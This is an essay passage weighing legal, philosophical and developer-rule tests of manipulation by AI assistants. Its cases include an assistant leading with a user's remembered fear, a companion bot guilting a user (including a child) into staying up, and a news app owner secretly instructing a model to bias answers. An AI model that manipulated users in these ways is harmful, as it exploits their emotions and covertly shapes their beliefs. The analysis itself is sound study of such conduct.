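In the table, "text" marks a verdict stated in a published document for the same kind of case, and "applied" marks one inferred from a more general test.

| Case | Legal tests | Philosophical accounts | Developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-sided facts | Unclear; one reply is probably not an interference (applied) | Split; depends on who chose the facts and why (applied) | Not allowed (text) |
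| 2. "Change my mind" | Allowed (text) | Not manipulative if the arguments are honest (applied) | Allowed (text) |
| 3. Unrequested correction | Allowed (text) | Not manipulative (applied) | Explaining allowed; OpenAI's 2025 text rules out trying to persuade (text) |
| 4. Remembered fear | Unclear; depends on what a reasonable user expects (applied) | Split between hidden influence and trickery (applied) | Allowed if accurate, relevant and explained on request (applied) |
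| 5. Guilt at bedtime | Probably not an interference with an adult's thought (applied) | Manipulative as pressure; less clearly as hidden influence (applied) | Not allowed (text) |
| 6. Leaning suggestions | Unclear; nobody intended the influence (applied) | Split; depends on how the company chose the suggestions (applied) | A fault to correct, though no rule fits well (applied) |
| 7. Small, common lean | Not an interference with any one reader (applied) | Not manipulative on most accounts (applied) | A fault to find and correct (applied) |

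Four of the developers' verdicts come from a text, compared with two of the legal ones and none of the philosophical ones. Developers write examples for assistants, while courts have decided few cases about the inner forum and most philosophers had human manipulators in mind. A verdict from a text isn't more likely to be right, though. OpenAI, for example, abandoned its advice about the flat-earther.

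The cases of the remembered fear, the companion bot and the small lean are worth examining further because changing one fact in each affects how it is judged differently under the three sets of criteria.

### Disclosing the remembered fear

OpenAI's latest revision covers the kind of memory feature that the woman with raised blood sugar is using. Cornelißen reports that a model should not use remembered information merely because it is available, but should weigh the benefit against the risks that the information is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that it will reach the wrong audience. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and answer fully and accurately if asked how it used earlier chats.

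The assistant can meet these conditions without volunteering anything. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as integrating such information "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes conversation pleasant, and a good family doctor does much the same. But the woman may have forgotten what she typed in March, and then she has no reason to ask why the answer begins with blindness.

Whether this counts as concealment in law depends on how we describe what a reasonable person would expect. If she switched the memory on, she presumably expects the product to remember her, but it is less clear that she expects it to pick the complication she dreads most and put it first. The second description seems better, though a court could reasonably disagree. Shaheed's factor concerns awareness of the influence, and she can know that a product has a memory while knowing little about how it will use it.

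Because the right is absolute, the advice's good purpose isn't enough to make it legitimate. Shaheed mentions allegations that finance apps in Kenya mined their users' phone data to predict when they were most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. The health assistant also uses what it knows about someone to find the message that will affect her most.

The means do differ, because by Anthropic's standard the appeal to her fear is relevant and the appeal to the borrower's desperation is not. Raised blood sugar can lead to eye disease, so her fear concerns what she is asking about. The borrower is desperate because his rent is due the next day, and he can't tell from his desperation whether the loan is a good one.

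Now suppose the assistant begins, "You told me in March that you worry about your sight, so I'll start with your eyes." This disclosure removes most of the legal doubt, because she can see the influence and ask for the general picture instead. It also satisfies the hidden-influence account and immediately gives her the explanation that OpenAI requires only on request.

On Noggle's account, disclosure changes nothing. If her blood sugar is barely above normal and the danger to her eyes is small, starting with blindness will frighten her more than the facts warrant, whether or not she knows why the assistant did it. The reminder of her father might make the fear worse. It would help to tell her how likely eye disease is at her blood sugar level and how many years it usually takes to develop. An assistant that told her this and also disclosed the source of the framing would satisfy every test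 here.

The model should give the disclosure only to the woman. If she asks for an email telling her manager about a doctor's appointment, her fear of blindness doesn't belong in it. Cornelißen gives a similar example, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

The law would also be firmer if the subject were politics. Shaheed reports that Spain's Constitutional Court found that political microtargeting threatens "ideological freedom", which scholars read as a mixture of freedom of thought and opinion. An assistant that used the same fear to promote a party's health policy would be much closer to the practice that concerned that court, and a sentence about March would be a weaker defence.

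### A child and the companion bot

The man who stays up with his companion bot has a weak legal claim. The bot doesn't threaten him, and closing the app would only spoil his mood. He chose an app that acts as though it cares for him. He can see the message, but perhaps not the company's reason for it, which is presumably to keep him subscribed. His claim is also weak because guilt may not count as a thought.

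Both developers nevertheless reject this kind of message. In an example from OpenAI, a user says he feels a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to talk. In the rejected one, it says it wishes it could hold him and tells him he is special. OpenAI also rejects a reply that encourages a user who is thinking of giving up on his friends to rely on the assistant instead. The bot's bedtime message resembles the rejected replies because the bot says it has a feeling and makes leaving unpleasant.

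Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The bot fails this standard even if the man enjoys the attention.

The law is more lenient here because freedom of thought protects people only from serious interference in what they think, whereas the developers also care about how well their users sleep and whether they see their friends. A company can discourage bad behavior in its model long before that behavior amounts to a human rights violation.

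If the user is thirteen, the legal verdict changes. The bot influences her behaviour and emotions, which the Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to prevent. One reason Shaheed gives for the stricter standard is that children's brains are more plastic and so more vulnerable to coercive alteration of their thoughts. Companies may also be able to tell when a child is easiest to influence. Shaheed cites a report that Facebook claimed it could identify when children felt "worthless" or needed "a confidence boost".

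The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age is also relevant if the harm is significant. One late night would hardly qualify, but months of lost sleep might, and so might a child no longer seeing her friends because the bot seemed hurt whenever she spent time with them.

The philosophical verdict is stronger here. The pressure is the same, but a child may believe that someone is sitting in the dark, while the man knows that no one is. If she does believe it, the message also deceives her, and her guilt rests on a false belief that the bot gave her. That makes the message more clearly wrong on the trickery account.

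The developers' verdict stays the same because the message was already unacceptable for adults. Age does affect one possible exception, which is the user's consent. An adult might ask for a possessive vampire in an interactive story and enjoy being made to feel guilty. A thirteen-year-old could make the same request, but her consent would count for much less.

The user's age is often unknown. A rule that forbids the bot from making any user feel guilty for leaving, unless the user has clearly asked for a character who does this, avoids having to guess, and adults lose very little by it.

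### A hidden instruction behind the small lean

The model begins with the cost to drivers in 55 answers out of 100. It is hard to blame anyone for this, since nobody wanted the lean and every answer is honest. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a small dishonesty can damage trust in all its later conversations. That is a good reason for strict honesty, but it doesn't apply to the order of two honest paragraphs. OpenAI's red line against large-scale manipulation probably doesn't apply either, since nobody is using the model to manipulate people.

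The lean is still worth correcting, but a developer has to measure it first, and a hundred answers are too few for that. A fair coin comes up heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of this size at the usual standard of statistical significance, a tester would need nearly 800 answers.

The developer must also decide which order is fair. Perhaps the cost to drivers deserves to come first. The developer could avoid that decision by having the model choose the order at random, much as some US states rotate the names on their ballots.

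Now suppose the owner of a popular news app opposes the tax and secretly instructs the model to start with the cost to drivers slightly more often than not. As before, 55 answers out of 100 start with that cost, and readers see no difference.

The legal verdict moves from "no" to "arguable". Somebody now intends the influence and hides it, so it fails on both Shaheed's factor of concealment and Khan's test of knowledge and consent, but a court that required a serious effect on each person would still find none. The AI Act's ban would probably still not apply, for the same reasons as in the retired teacher's case.

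Under the hidden-influence account, the app's readers are now manipulated. Noggle would excuse the owner if he sincerely thinks the cost deserves more attention. But if the owner advertises the answers as neutral, he also gives readers a belief he knows is false, and Noggle would count that against him.

OpenAI's 2025 text is permissive about a single reply. In one example, an operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves a reply that argues against affirmative action and rejects a balanced one. It acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but says operators generally have broad latitude. It adds only that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and could lead to action against the operator's account.

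That example is easier to defend than the news app because the approved reply opens with a plain "No", so the user can at least tell that he is hearing one side, which readers of the carbon tax answers can't. OpenAI's text also has an exception for places where people expect objectivity, ChatGPT in particular. There the assistant must not let a third party's customisation introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. A news app that promises neutral answers ought to fall under the same exception, although an operator could argue from the wording that it doesn't.

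The red line is the better basis for stopping the owner, because it covers every deployment and in this case someone is using the model to covertly influence millions of people. Enforcing it still depends on OpenAI finding out. The company, or an auditor with access to the app's instructions, could find out by reading a single sentence in them, which the model also reads before every answer.
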